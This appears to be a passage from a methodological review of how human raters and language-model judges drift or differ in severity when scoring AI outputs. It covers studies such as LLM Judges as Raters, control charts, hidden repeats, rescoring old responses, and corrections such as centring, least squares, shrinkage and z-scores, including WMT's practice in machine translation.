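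Reward models can also add their own centrality. If a model's predictions minimise squared error and explain half of the variance in human scores, their standard deviation is only about 71 per cent of that of the human scores. *RewardVerse* (2026) compared six video reward models with human ratings and found that most gave scores in a narrow range or scores clearly shifted from the human ones. The reduced spread of such predictions may be one reason for this pattern.

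### Automated judges have offsets too

Replacing human raters with a single language model helps comparisons because the same judge scores every model, so any constant offset in its scores cancels out. This works only while the judge stays the same, and it doesn't help when the score itself matters, such as when a developer releases any model that averages 8 or more.

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested how large and stable such offsets are. Its author fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve language models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, each three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below them, a range of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so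 a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would not have detected these differences.

On English essays, trained human raters differed from each other far less than the 11 judges did. The two raters' averages were about 1 per cent of the scale apart, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 per cent. Eleven judges will usually span more than two people, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large as that implied by the two raters' scores. The raters had trained for these particular essays, so the contrast may be smaller with untrained crowd workers.

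New versions of a judge brought large jumps in severity. All five changes of version that the audit tested shifted the scores by more than chance could explain:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (0–1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

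If a school scored one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, the second group of students would appear to be 133 points worse even if they were equally good. A developer who compares a new chatbot's scores with stored scores from an older judge risks the same error. It isn't always possible to keep using the old judge. For example, one provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from the service in the middle of the audit.

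Two of the predictions failed. When severity changed, agreement with human scores clearly moved in four of the five cases instead of staying the same as predicted, so developers have some chance of noticing the change. Correcting for severity also didn't clearly reorder the judges when the audit ranked them by agreement with people. The largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance, though the test could have missed smaller reversals. The test also concerned only the choice of a judge, so it doesn't show that severity is harmless when different judges score different chatbots.

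Asking a judge several times doesn't remove its offset, and most of the judges gave an essay nearly the same score each time. Subtracting the offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points, which is a reduction of only about 30 per cent in squared error. Much of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays and from errors in the human scores, since each essay had only one human rating.

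The judges in that audit were mostly severe, but automated judges can also be lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a computer task. Most accepted too many failures, while a smaller group was too strict. Accepting an unfinished task was every judge's most common mistake and made up two-thirds of all errors. Developers who use such verdicts as rewards will reward agents for stopping early.

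Some of the leniency resembles that of human managers. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies and told it to give the lowest of five ratings to the worst 20 per cent. It gave that rating to 0.2 per cent of them, and to 0.8 per cent when it rated five at a time. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this leniency from human writing, which tends to be positive about leaders. When the model had numerical evidence of how well workers had done a task, however, it rated them more accurately than people did and was not lenient, even when told that the rating would affect a worker's bonus. Leniency therefore seems to depend on how much evidence the judge has, and rating open-ended chatbot answers may be closer to rating the chief executives.

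Training can also make a judge's scores bunch together. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The trained versions mostly scored translations around 8 on a scale from 0 to 9, regardless of how the human scores were spread. Stronger bunching was associated with lower correlation with human scores. In the most extreme case, one model's correlation on English-German translations fell from 0.33 to 0.08 after training. The trained versions were still better judges in most of the tests, probably because they understood the task better, so the training is worthwhile despite the bunching.

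### Judges fitted to human scores

Developers often try to solve these problems by choosing or training a judge to match human scores, but the match may hold only under the conditions in which they measured it. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scores that 12 people and six language models gave the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The average human and model scores agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a lack of precision on the shorter scale can't explain the difference. Developers may therefore need to recheck a judge when they change the scale. A judge matched to one round of human scores can also stop matching people as their standards change.

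Agreement on average between human and AI raters can hide disagreement about individual outputs. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* compared eight human raters with 17 language models on 1,600 news summaries. After adjusting for how severely each rater scored, the two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37. The study also estimated how hard each summary was to judge by measuring how far its scores differed from a statistical model's predictions. The two groups' difficulty estimates had a correlation of only 0.15 when the study treated each criterion separately. The language models had particular trouble judging factual consistency, and the people had particular trouble judging coherence. If developers request human review only for the kinds of output that people usually find hard to judge, they will miss many of the cases in which an automated judge is likely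 to go wrong.

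## Detecting biased and drifting raters

The simplest checks use scores an evaluator already has. Others need extra scores from the same raters, from experts, or from current raters who rescore old outputs. These extra scores help separate causes that the simplest checks can't.

### Averages, spread and use of the scale

For each rater, an evaluator can calculate the average score, the standard deviation, and how often the rater uses each point of the scale. A low average suggests severity, and a small standard deviation suggests centrality. The evaluator can use the counts to distinguish raters with the same average, such as one who gives only 3s and one who gives equal numbers of 1s and 5s.

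All these figures also depend on which outputs the rater scored. Suppose one rater averages 4.1 out of 5 and another averages 3.2. The second rater may be more severe, or may have scored mostly answers to hard coding questions. If both average 3.3 on the 40 answers they both scored, the gap probably came from the other answers. Similarly, a rater's scores may have a small spread only because the outputs were about equally good.

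Assigning outputs to raters at random makes the raters' average scores comparable, apart from chance differences. If scores from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 15 points, and two raters with the same scoring habits each score 25 random outputs, their averages will differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. With 100 outputs each, this will happen about one time in 50.

Comparing raters within the same batch removes the effect of changes in the outputs between batches. Zhang and Esposito compared the two reviewers of the AI job interviewer this way and found that the gap between them on critical failures, such as dropped sessions, narrowed over time. In the first five batches the reviewers shared, the percentage of recordings flagged by reviewer B was 0.6 to 7.2 points lower than reviewer A's. In the next three full batches, the difference was at most 0.6 points. B may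 have become stricter or A more lenient. But failures also became rarer over the summer, which left less to disagree about, and each batch's figure is noisy.

### Scores in the order of scoring

An evaluator can see when a rater changed by putting the rater's scores in the order they were given and averaging them in blocks. Zamaraeva and colleagues divided each annotator's labels for the phrase "rather than" into fifths. In successive fifths, one annotator called 6, 11, 10, 12 and 8 per cent of the uses annoying, and the other called 5, 6, 8, 6 and 9 per cent annoying. Neither trend was statistically significant. The first annotator felt increasingly annoyed as the work went on, but the share of uses they called annoying did not keep rising.

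A rater's average can stay flat even when they start rating one kind of output differently. The same annotator found none of 143 uses from 2019 annoying in the first batch and 4 of 100 in the second. Four labels are little evidence, but they show why different kinds of output are worth plotting separately.

If the outputs have known correct answers, the evaluator can plot accuracy instead of the average score. Mou and colleagues did this for people who each labelled 200 images in a row. One annotator, who passed eight of ten attention checks, improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. Comparing only the first and last blocks could miss most of these changes.

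These plots are easiest to interpret when the outputs come in random order. Otherwise, a stronger model added halfway through the project will raise everyone's scores. When two people label the same outputs, plotting the difference between their labels removes much of this problem. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) applies this method to 1,296 queries that annotators labelled for whether empathy was applicable. An automatic detector found two to four local changes in each series of differences. Each change means that the two annotators' labelling shifted relative to each other, but it doesn't show whose labelling shifted. If both annotators become more lenient by the same amount, the difference stays the same.

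### Control charts

People who look at many plots will see trends in noise. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, sets in advance how far an average must move before someone investigates. Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues (2011), in *Quality Control Charts in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, describe the usual form, with a centre line at the expected value and a limit on each side:

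limits = expected average ± 3 × standard deviation of the average

Omar's *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings* proposes one chart for the mean of the ratings and another for their standard deviation. The first can show a change in severity, and the second can show a change in how much of the scale raters use.

Suppose a rater scores 25 random outputs a day and has averaged 62 out of 100 in the past, with a standard deviation of 15. The daily average then has a standard deviation of 15 ÷ √25, or 3 points, so control limits three standard deviations from the mean are 53 and 71.

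| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 63 | 66 | 67 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 72 |

The average crosses the upper limit on day 8. Schafer and colleagues list other warning signs, including seven points in a row on the same side of the centre line, or four out of five more than one standard deviation from it. The second sign had already appeared on day 7, when four of the last five averages were above 65.

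An unchanged rater's daily average will fall outside the limits about once in 370 days. But an evaluator who charts 50 raters for 20 days should expect two or three false alarms, and more if they also use the other rules. Small shifts can take a long time to detect. If a rater becomes 3 points more lenient, the daily average will take about 44 days to cross the upper limit, or about six days if the rater scores 100 outputs a day.

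A control chart can flag a change in scores without showing what caused it. In 2001, charts for Maryland's school tests flagged one version of the third-grade writing test. Only 11 per cent of its scores were at the bottom of the scale, compared with an average of about 23 per cent in earlier years. The state's advisers considered this a desirable trend that could reflect better education. More lenient raters could have produced the same chart, so Maryland needed other evidence. It had raters rescore a sample of the previous year's papers, which allowed it to adjust for differences between the two years' raters.

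### Why agreement is a poor alarm

High agreement doesn't show that raters' standards have held, because agreement coefficients cannot detect shared drift.

Agreement can also fall when no rater has changed. Cohen's kappa, a common coefficient for labels, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters independently check chatbot answers for faults. Each catches 80 per cent of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. If 30 per cent of answers are faulty, kappa is 0.59. If a better model reduces that share to 5 per cent, kappa falls to 0.33, although the raters are just as accurate and agree more often, on 89 per cent of answers instead of 84. Kappa falls because it discounts chance agreement, and two raters who call almost everything sound would agree on most answers by chance.

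Different coefficients can also give very different results for the same labels. When Zamaraeva and colleagues compared their two annotators' "annoying" labels with all other labels, kappa was 0.18 but Gwet's AC1 was 0.86. The annotators agreed on about 88 per cent of the uses, but chance agreement is about 85 per cent under kappa's formula and about 15 per cent under AC1's. AC1 is high because the annotators agreed that most uses were acceptable, while kappa is low because they rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. Of the 138 uses that at least one annotator found annoying, both chose only 19.

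A low coefficient also doesn't show why raters disagree. The four raters of product ideas had an alpha near zero, largely because they differed in severity, even though their rankings partly agreed. Comparing each rater's scores with the average of the others' scores on the same outputs is a more useful way to find a rater whose scoring has drifted. The fit statistics of many-facet Rasch models are a more elaborate way to find raters with unusual scores.

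### Hidden repeats

An anchor item is a saved output that raters score at different times. It is a stricter check on shared drift than the frozen model pairs on Chatbot Arena, where the models gave new answers each time. An anchor item is a hidden repeat if the same person scores it twice without knowing.

For each item a rater scores twice, the evaluator subtracts the first score from the second. The average of these changes estimates the rater's drift. The standard deviation of the changes measures the rater's inconsistency, and is about √2 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single score because both scores contain noise.

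For each batch, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 40 uses that each annotator had labeled early and showed them to that annotator again later under new identifiers. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which suggests noise without a clear drift. But the test could have missed a moderate drift because annotators called fewer than one use in ten annoying.

A handful of repeats can also make a rater look more consistent than they are. In a later set, the first annotator gave the same label on all ten hidden repeats. A rater who changes their label on a quarter of repeats would still match all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

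Repeated ratings are a less reliable test of drift when raters remember the outputs. If a rater remembers half of the repeated outputs and gives them their old scores, a true drift of 6 points will look like 3, and the rater will seem more consistent than they are. Familiarity can also change a score, for example if the rater likes a text more the second time or notices a fault they missed before. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reduced the risk by waiting a substantial time and reversing the order of the two responses in each pair. It also helps to repeat plain outputs rather than memorable ones. Researchers can also give the anchor to raters who have never seen it, but then differences between people can look like drift.

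### Items with known scores

Evaluators can also mix outputs that experts have already scored into the raters' work, as the supervisors of the school-test raters did. The average difference between a rater's scores and the experts' scores estimates the rater's offset. If that difference changes in the same direction for all the raters, they are probably drifting together.

The evaluator has to record whether each rating is above or below the reference rating. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes seven trained annotators who coded AI responses on 20 attributes, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then coded again. Its main measure was how often each annotator matched a standard set by three experts. A match rate can show that an annotator has become less accurate, but not whether they have become more severe or more lenient.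 For six attributes, neighbouring categories also counted as a match, which could hide a consistent shift of one category. Raters who score items they have recently discussed may also improve partly because they remember the discussion.

Expert scores are expensive, and experts can also disagree or drift. Catch items are cheaper because the right answer is obvious. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, which an attentive annotator should recognize. These items can catch people who aren't reading, but a careful rater who scores everything 10 points too low will pass them.

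### A repeated idea and 63 scientists

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) used hidden repeats to test whether scientists' standards change, and whether this can make an AI system seem to improve. Sixty-three researchers from six departments at Duke University completed two surveys, with a median of 23 days between them. In each survey, they scored seven research ideas from 0 to 10 for overall quality and rated them on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh came from a recent paper close to the participant's field and appeared in both surveys, in the same format as the AI ideas. Participants did not know that an idea would return.

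The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points (95 per cent interval −0.12 to 1.01), which was not statistically significant. Under different rules for removing outliers, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and was significant under some of them. Ratings also rose slightly on seven of the eight criteria, but none of those changes was significant. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence for a general upward drift.

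The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is better. The reliability of the repeated scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.76. The noise in a single score had a standard deviation of 1.585 points, which gives

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

The √2 appears because both scores contain noise, and the 1.96 sets the usual 95 per cent threshold. A scientist who gives an idea 4 in the first survey and 8 in the second may therefore not have changed their standard, and one repeat per person is not enough to tell whether an individual has.

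If the noise is independent, the smallest detectable change falls to 4.4 ÷ √*n* points with *n* repeats, so detecting a one-point shift in one rater takes about 20 repeats. Averaging over people reduces the noise in the same way, which is why the interval for the group was much narrower than 4.4 points. Even so, a study with one repeat per person would need about 200 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true average drift of 0.44 points.

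The study also tested whether human ratings had improved the AI system. The system had a pool of 100 ideas for each participating scientist. In the first survey, the scientists saw six ideas that an automated evaluator had selected using preset weights. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the evaluator to the scientists' first ratings and had it select six ideas from the same pool for the second survey. The second selection scored 0.29 points higher.

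To correct for drift, they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea from that person's change on the AI ideas. This changed the average gain from 0.29 to −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the improvement disappeared after the correction, but the interval still includes 0.29, so the system may have improved by that much or not at all. The correction relied on one repeat rating per person, and the noise in that rating carried into the result.

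Other evidence also suggests that the 0.44-point correction was too large. In a side test, 24 other researchers scored all seven of their ideas twice, and the average rose by only 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. In the main study, an average of 2.8 of the six AI ideas appeared in both surveys. The ideas that appeared in only one survey account for a raw gain of 0.57 points. Since the gain over all six ideas was 0.29, the scores of the shared ideas probably barely changed.

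That last estimate assumes that the number of shared ideas was unrelated to the size of the gain. The evaluator may also have kept ideas whose first scores were high by luck. Those scores would tend to fall the second time and hide some upward drift. Still, the shared ideas provide about 175 more repeats, and a correction using both these and the original 63 would have been more precise.

### Scoring old outputs again

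Testing organizations often have current raters score a sample of old responses. This avoids the memory problem if the raters haven't seen the responses before, but the result can depend on which responses the organization picks. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a report from the testing organization ETS, illustrates this with three samples of 100 responses scored 1 or 2. In all three samples, the current raters give a 1 to half of the responses that first got a 1 and half of those that first got a 2. They give the rest a 2.

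| First scores of the sample | First average | New average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones and 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | No drift |
| 10 ones and 90 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | More severe |
| 80 ones and 20 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

The usual test for paired scores treats both apparent changes as highly significant. (The printed table seems to have the labels of the two occasions swapped, so the figures here follow the report's description of its method.)

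The same thing happens with more consistent raters. Suppose 80 per cent of a chatbot's old answers are good, and the old and new raters each judge 90 per cent of answers correctly. The old raters passed 74 per cent of the answers. A developer picks 50 answers that passed and 50 that failed. The new raters will pass about 44 of the first group and 17 of the second, or 61 in all, and will seem more lenient than the old raters, who passed 50. But nearly a third of the failed answers were good ones that the old raters had misjudged, and the new raters passed most of these.

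The choice of answers affects agreement too. In this example, the old and new raters agree on about 82 per cent of a random sample but only 77 per cent of the 50/50 sample. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (2023) warns that this choice can strongly affect both exact agreement and the usual paired test. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) had studied this effect earlier in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*.

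In 2024 Donoghue and Eckerly proposed a solution, which is to compare only responses that started with the same score:

1. During the original scoring, a second rater also scores a sample of the responses.
2. The evaluator takes the responses in that sample whose first score was 1 and lists their second scores.
3. Later, current raters score a selection of old responses, and the evaluator lists the new scores of those whose first score was 1.
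4. The evaluator compares the two lists. Errors in the first score should affect both equally, so a difference beyond chance suggests that the raters' standards differ.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every other first score and combines the differences.

In the version that performed best, the combined statistic is

*E* = Σ (*w* × difference) ÷ √Σ (*w*² × squared standard error of the difference)

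Each difference is between the average scores in the two lists, and *w* is how often that first score occurred in the original scoring. By the usual standard, an *E* above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as drift.

In the chatbot example, a second rater at the time of the original scoring would have passed about 88 per cent of the answers that first passed and 35 per cent of those that first failed. If current raters pass 94 and 50 per cent respectively, they are more lenient by 6 and 15 percentage points. The overall shift is about 8 points when these differences are weighted by the original shares of passes (74 per cent) and fails (26 per cent). This weighted figure does not depend on how many answers of each kind the developer picked.

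Donoghue and Sgammato tested the method in 78,750 simulated conditions, with 50 to 1,000 responses each. The usual paired tests raised far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of each score. The tests that compare responses with the same first score had an average false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent or less with every type of sample, and detected 75 to 79 per cent of real changes on average. Donoghue and Sgammato also introduced versions that use only the order of the scores. These did almost as well as the 2024 versions, which assume equal steps between scores, so evaluators can use them for ordinal scales.

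The method depends on second scores from the time of the original scoring, which many AI developers won't have. A developer without them can choose old outputs at random, so that the mix of first scores is about the same as in the original data. The usual paired test then has about the right rate of false alarms. But a random sample may contain few outputs with rare scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, combines both kinds of selection, partly to get enough examples of rare scores to find and correct problems in how raters apply the rubric.

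Old chatbot answers also need to be checked for facts that have changed. An answer that correctly named a country's president in 2024 may now be wrong, and a rater who gives it a lower score for that reason has not become more severe.

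## Centring, z-scores and rater offsets

Centring is the simplest correction for severity. The evaluator subtracts each rater's average from all of that rater's scores, then averages the results for each model:

centred score = score − rater's average

In the earlier example of models A and B, which deserve 6.0 and 6.5, the lenient rater gives 80 per cent of A's scores and 20 per cent of B's, and the severe rater gives the rest. If each rater gives 100 scores without noise, the averages are

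| Rater | Model A | Model B | All 100 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7.0 (80 scores) | 7.5 (20 scores) | 7.1 |
| Severe | 5.0 (20 scores) | 5.5 (80 scores) | 5.4 |

B's raw average is 0.7 points below A's. After centring, the lenient rater's scores are −0.1 for A and +0.4 for B, and the severe rater's are −0.4 and +0.1. A then averages −0.16 and B +0.16. B is now correctly ahead, but its lead of 0.32 is well short of the true 0.5.

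Centring doesn't fully correct for rater offsets because each rater's average also depends on the quality of the outputs they rated. The two offsets differ by 2 points, but the raters' averages differ by only 1.7 because the severe rater saw more outputs from the better model. Centring treats this 0.3-point difference in quality as part of the difference between the raters' offsets.

With two models and constant rater offsets, centring can shrink the true gap but can't reverse it. With three models, centring can reverse the order of two of them, even when the raters have no offsets. Suppose models A, B and C deserve scores of 6, 6.5 and 3. One rater scores 50 outputs from A and 50 from C, and another scores 50 from A and 50 from B. The first rater's average is 4.5, so A gets +1.5. The second rater's average is 6.25, so A gets −0.25 and B gets +0.25. The raw averages correctly rank B above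 A, but after centring A averages +0.625 and beats B, because half of A's scores come from a rater who also scored a very weak model.

### Estimating offsets and quality together

An evaluator can avoid this problem by estimating the raters' offsets and the models' quality at the same time:

score = model's quality + rater's offset + noise

The method of least squares finds the values that make the sum of the squared noise as small as possible. To get a single answer, the evaluator also has to fix one rater's offset at zero, or make the offsets average zero. Software solves the equations directly, but the same answer comes from repeating two steps:

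1. Estimate each model's quality by subtracting the raters' current offsets from its scores and averaging. The offsets start at zero.
2. Estimate each rater's offset as the average difference between the rater's scores and the estimated quality of the models they scored.

In the example, the estimated gap for B goes from −0.7 to +0.07, +0.34 and +0.44, and settles at the true +0.5.

With two models, the result has a simple form. Each rater has their own gap, which is their average score for B minus their average score for A, and least squares takes a weighted average of these gaps:

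estimated gap = Σ (*w* × rater's gap) ÷ Σ *w*

*w* = (scores for A × scores for B) ÷ (scores for A + scores for B)

Both raters in the example have a gap of 0.5 and a weight of 16. If each had scored 50 outputs from each model, their weights would have been 25. With noise of 1 point per score, the uneven split raises the standard error of the gap from 0.14 to 0.18, and the evaluator would need 56 per cent more scores to bring it back to 0.14. The correction therefore removes the bias of a poor assignment but does not restore the lost precision.

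A rater who scored only one model has a weight of zero. If every rater scored only one model, no rater's scores compare the models, and no calculation can recover a comparison. Suppose the lenient rater scores only A and gives it 7.0, and the severe rater scores only B and gives it 5.5. These scores fit qualities of 6.0 for A and 6.5 for B with rater offsets of +1 and −1, but they fit qualities of 7.0 and 5.5 with no offsets equally well. Some statistical software drops one of the terms and still prints an estimate, so the evaluator has to check which raters scored which models before running it.

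| Method | B's lead with equal shares | B's lead with 80/20 shares | B's lead with one model per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | +0.5 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Centring | +0.5 | +0.32 | 0 |
| Least squares | +0.5 | +0.5 | No unique answer |

Not every rater has to score every model. If one rater scores A and B and another scores B and C, least squares can compare A with C through B, though the result combines the errors of both comparisons.

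Zhang and Esposito used least squares to separate changes in the AI job interviewer from changes in its reviewers, with a term for each batch of recordings instead of each model. They say the method requires that reviewers be linked through shared batches, that their severity stay constant, and that the assignment of recordings within a batch be unrelated to difficulty. The result is also relative, since it shows how the agent changed on reviewer A's scale but not whether A or B was right about the agent.

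A stricter version of the method gives every output its own term, so that it compares raters only on outputs they both scored. This prevents a rater who happened to get one model's easiest outputs from looking lenient. But it needs much more overlap between raters than most evaluations have. In the WMT 2026 data that *In the Blind* used, only 19.2 per cent of the combinations of text segment and translation system had more than one annotation.

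### Raters with few scores

An offset estimated from a handful of scores is mostly noise, and subtracting it can do more harm than good. Shrinkage reduces the correction according to how many scores the rater has given:

shrunk offset = estimated offset × *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

*k* = variance of the noise ÷ variance of the offsets in the pool

Here *n* is the rater's number of scores, and the noise includes differences between a model's outputs. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and the offsets a standard deviation of 1, so *k* is 4. A rater who seems 2 points too lenient after four scores gets a correction of 1 point. If the rater still seemed 2 points too lenient after 100 scores, the correction would be 1.92 points.

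For raters with four scores each, subtracting the full estimated offset leaves a typical error of 1 point, which is no better than making no correction. Shrinking the estimate reduces the typical error to about 0.7 points, but it undercorrects raters who really are unusual because it attributes part of their difference to chance.

Shrinkage also assumes that raters' offsets are unrelated to which models they scored. If a developer brings in strict experts for the newest model only, pulling their offsets towards the pool's average leaves part of their severity in that model's score. A statistical model that treats offsets as random draws can estimate the difference between two models even when no rater scored both, but only by assuming that the two groups of raters are equally strict on average.

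### Dividing by the standard deviation

A z-score corrects for the spread of a rater's scores as well as their average:

*z* = (score − rater's average) ÷ rater's standard deviation

If two raters score the same outputs and one stays closer to the middle of the scale, dividing each rater's scores by that rater's standard deviation makes them comparable. But the standard deviation, like the average, depends on the outputs as well as the rater. Using z-scores therefore means assuming that every rater saw outputs with the same average quality and spread.

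Dividing by a rater's standard deviation amplifies noise when the outputs that rater scored were all alike in quality. Suppose two equally careful raters both have noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. One scores outputs whose quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The other scores outputs that are all equally good, so the scores vary only through noise and have a standard deviation of 1. A one-point mistake becomes 0.45 in the first rater's z-scores and 1 in the second's. After z-scoring, the second rater's noise has five times the variance of the first's.

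Z-scoring also magnifies small differences when a rater barely uses the scale. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, describe an annotator who scored 100 translated segments on a slider from 0 to 100 and kept every score between 83 and 87. The standard deviation of those scores is about 0.8, so a difference of one point, perhaps six pixels on the screen, becomes 1.3 standard deviations. An annotator whose scores had a standard deviation of 20 would have to move the slider 26 points to have the same effect. If an annotator gives every segment the same score, the formula divides by zero, and WMT removed such annotators.

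Z-scoring also keeps the shape of each rater's score distribution. Another annotator in the same data scored 53 segments between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and almost all the rest in the low thirties. These clusters lie close to tick marks on the slider, so the annotator was in effect using a scale with a few steps. Z-scoring only shifts and rescales the scores, so it can't turn these clusters into the smooth range that other annotators used.

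A z-score has no fixed meaning outside its study. A score of 0 is the rater's average, so it doesn't show whether a model is good enough to release, and it can represent a different level of quality in an evaluation of different models.

Z-scores work best when each rater scores the same mix of sources. In *ELQA* (2022), a study of questions about English, raters scored five answers to each question, three from automated systems and two from a website's users, so each rater's average gave equal weight to all five sources. The study also calculated z-scores separately for each criterion, which helps when a rater is severe on one and lenient on another.

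### Z-scores in machine translation

WMT's organizers have struggled with differences in how raters score for two decades. Knowles and Lo recount that in 2006 the organizers collected scores from 1 to 5 and normalized them because annotators used the scale differently. In 2008 the organizers replaced these scores with rankings of translations, partly because annotator agreement was low. Yvette Graham, Timothy Baldwin and colleagues then developed direct assessment, in which annotators score each translation from 0 to 100 and the evaluator standardizes each annotator's scores. WMT tried it in 2016 and made it the main method in 2017. According to *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019), the organizers in those years converted each annotator's scores to z-scores, averaged them for each segment, and then averaged the segment scores for each system.

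At first, nearly every batch of about 100 segments contained translations from every system, so the annotators saw similar mixes. In 2019 WMT began to show annotators whole documents so that they could judge sentences in context. With ten or more systems and documents of ten or more sentences, one batch couldn't hold every system's translation of a document. In the English-Lithuanian contest that year, two systems typically shared only about half of their batches. As a result, a system's z-score depended on which other systems happened to be in its batches.

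Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, uses batches of four scores to show that a translation's z-score depends on the other scores in its batch. A score of 50 has a z-score of 0 in a batch scored 25, 50, 50 and 75, +0.39 in a batch scored 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch scored 25, 50, 75 and 100. The batches may differ because the annotators differed in severity, or because one batch contained a very bad translation and another a very good one.

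To measure the effect on real rankings, Knowles recalculated the results of 46 contests from 2018 to 2020 without certain translations. If z-scores removed only the annotators' scoring habits, the remaining systems should stay in the same order.

| Translations removed | Order changed, single sentences | Order changed, whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 contests | 18 of 25 contests |
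| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems trading places. But removing the human translations also changed the groups of statistically distinguishable systems in 12 of the 25 document contests, compared with 1 of the 21 other contests. The loss of data can't fully explain this, because rankings also changed when Knowles kept the human translations and only lowered their scores. In the 2020 English-German contest, AFRL was ahead of PROMT_NMT, but not significantly. Knowles left both systems' own scores unchanged and divided the human translations' scores by 1.5, which made AFRL significantly better than PROMT_NMT. When she divided them by 2 instead, AFRL became significantly worse.

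A system's raw average doesn't have this weakness because it uses only that system's scores. But raw averages don't correct for annotators' severity, so Knowles's results don't show that raw rankings would have been more accurate.

Riley and colleagues measured how often repeated studies gave the same ranking under each option, and z-scores gave the most stable rankings. The gain was usually modest when one translator rated every system's version of a document and all translators did equal amounts of work, because this design had already cancelled most of the differences in severity. The gain was large when a few translators did most of the work or when some rated more outputs from one system than from another. In ungrouped studies, only giving all translators the same average helped slightly less than z-scores. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly because they help most in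 studies that don't follow the paper's other recommendations.

These results may look more favourable to z-scores than Knowles's, but the two tests differ because Riley and colleagues assigned outputs to translators at random, which gave each translator a roughly similar mix even without grouping. A stable ranking can also be wrong. In the three-model example, centring would put A ahead of B in every repetition. Riley and colleagues warn that a less variable ranking could be further from the true one.

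Z-scores also cannot help if annotators judge the wrong thing. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last, both when they only read the translations and when they also heard them, and standardizing the scores did not change this.

### A shared set for every rater

A better source for each annotator's average and standard deviation is a fixed set of outputs that all annotators score, as proposed by Knowles and by Knowles and Lo. Differences between the averages on this set must come from the annotators. The evaluator then uses each annotator's average and standard deviation to standardise the rest of their scores.

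WMT collected shared sets in 2022, with up to 100 segments for each of six language pairs. Annotators used the scale in much the same way on these segments as in their other work, which supports using the set for correction. The set takes up a smaller part of the work for annotators who score more segments. It was less than 3 per cent for the typical English-Chinese annotator, who scored 3,600 other segments, and 11 per cent for English-Japanese, but a third for an annotator who scored only one other batch of 200. The set also needs both good and bad outputs, because it is hard to tell from someone's scores for excellent outputs how they would score poor ones.

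Every annotator in the 2025 contest completed one fixed control task for the same purpose (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The official score was nevertheless a plain average of the segment scores. Each one-hour task contained translations from several systems, which limits how much an annotator's severity can distort the ranking. English-Czech had a single annotator, whose constant offset can't affect the ranking. Some researchers still standardize scores, and *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* used z-scores in the same year.

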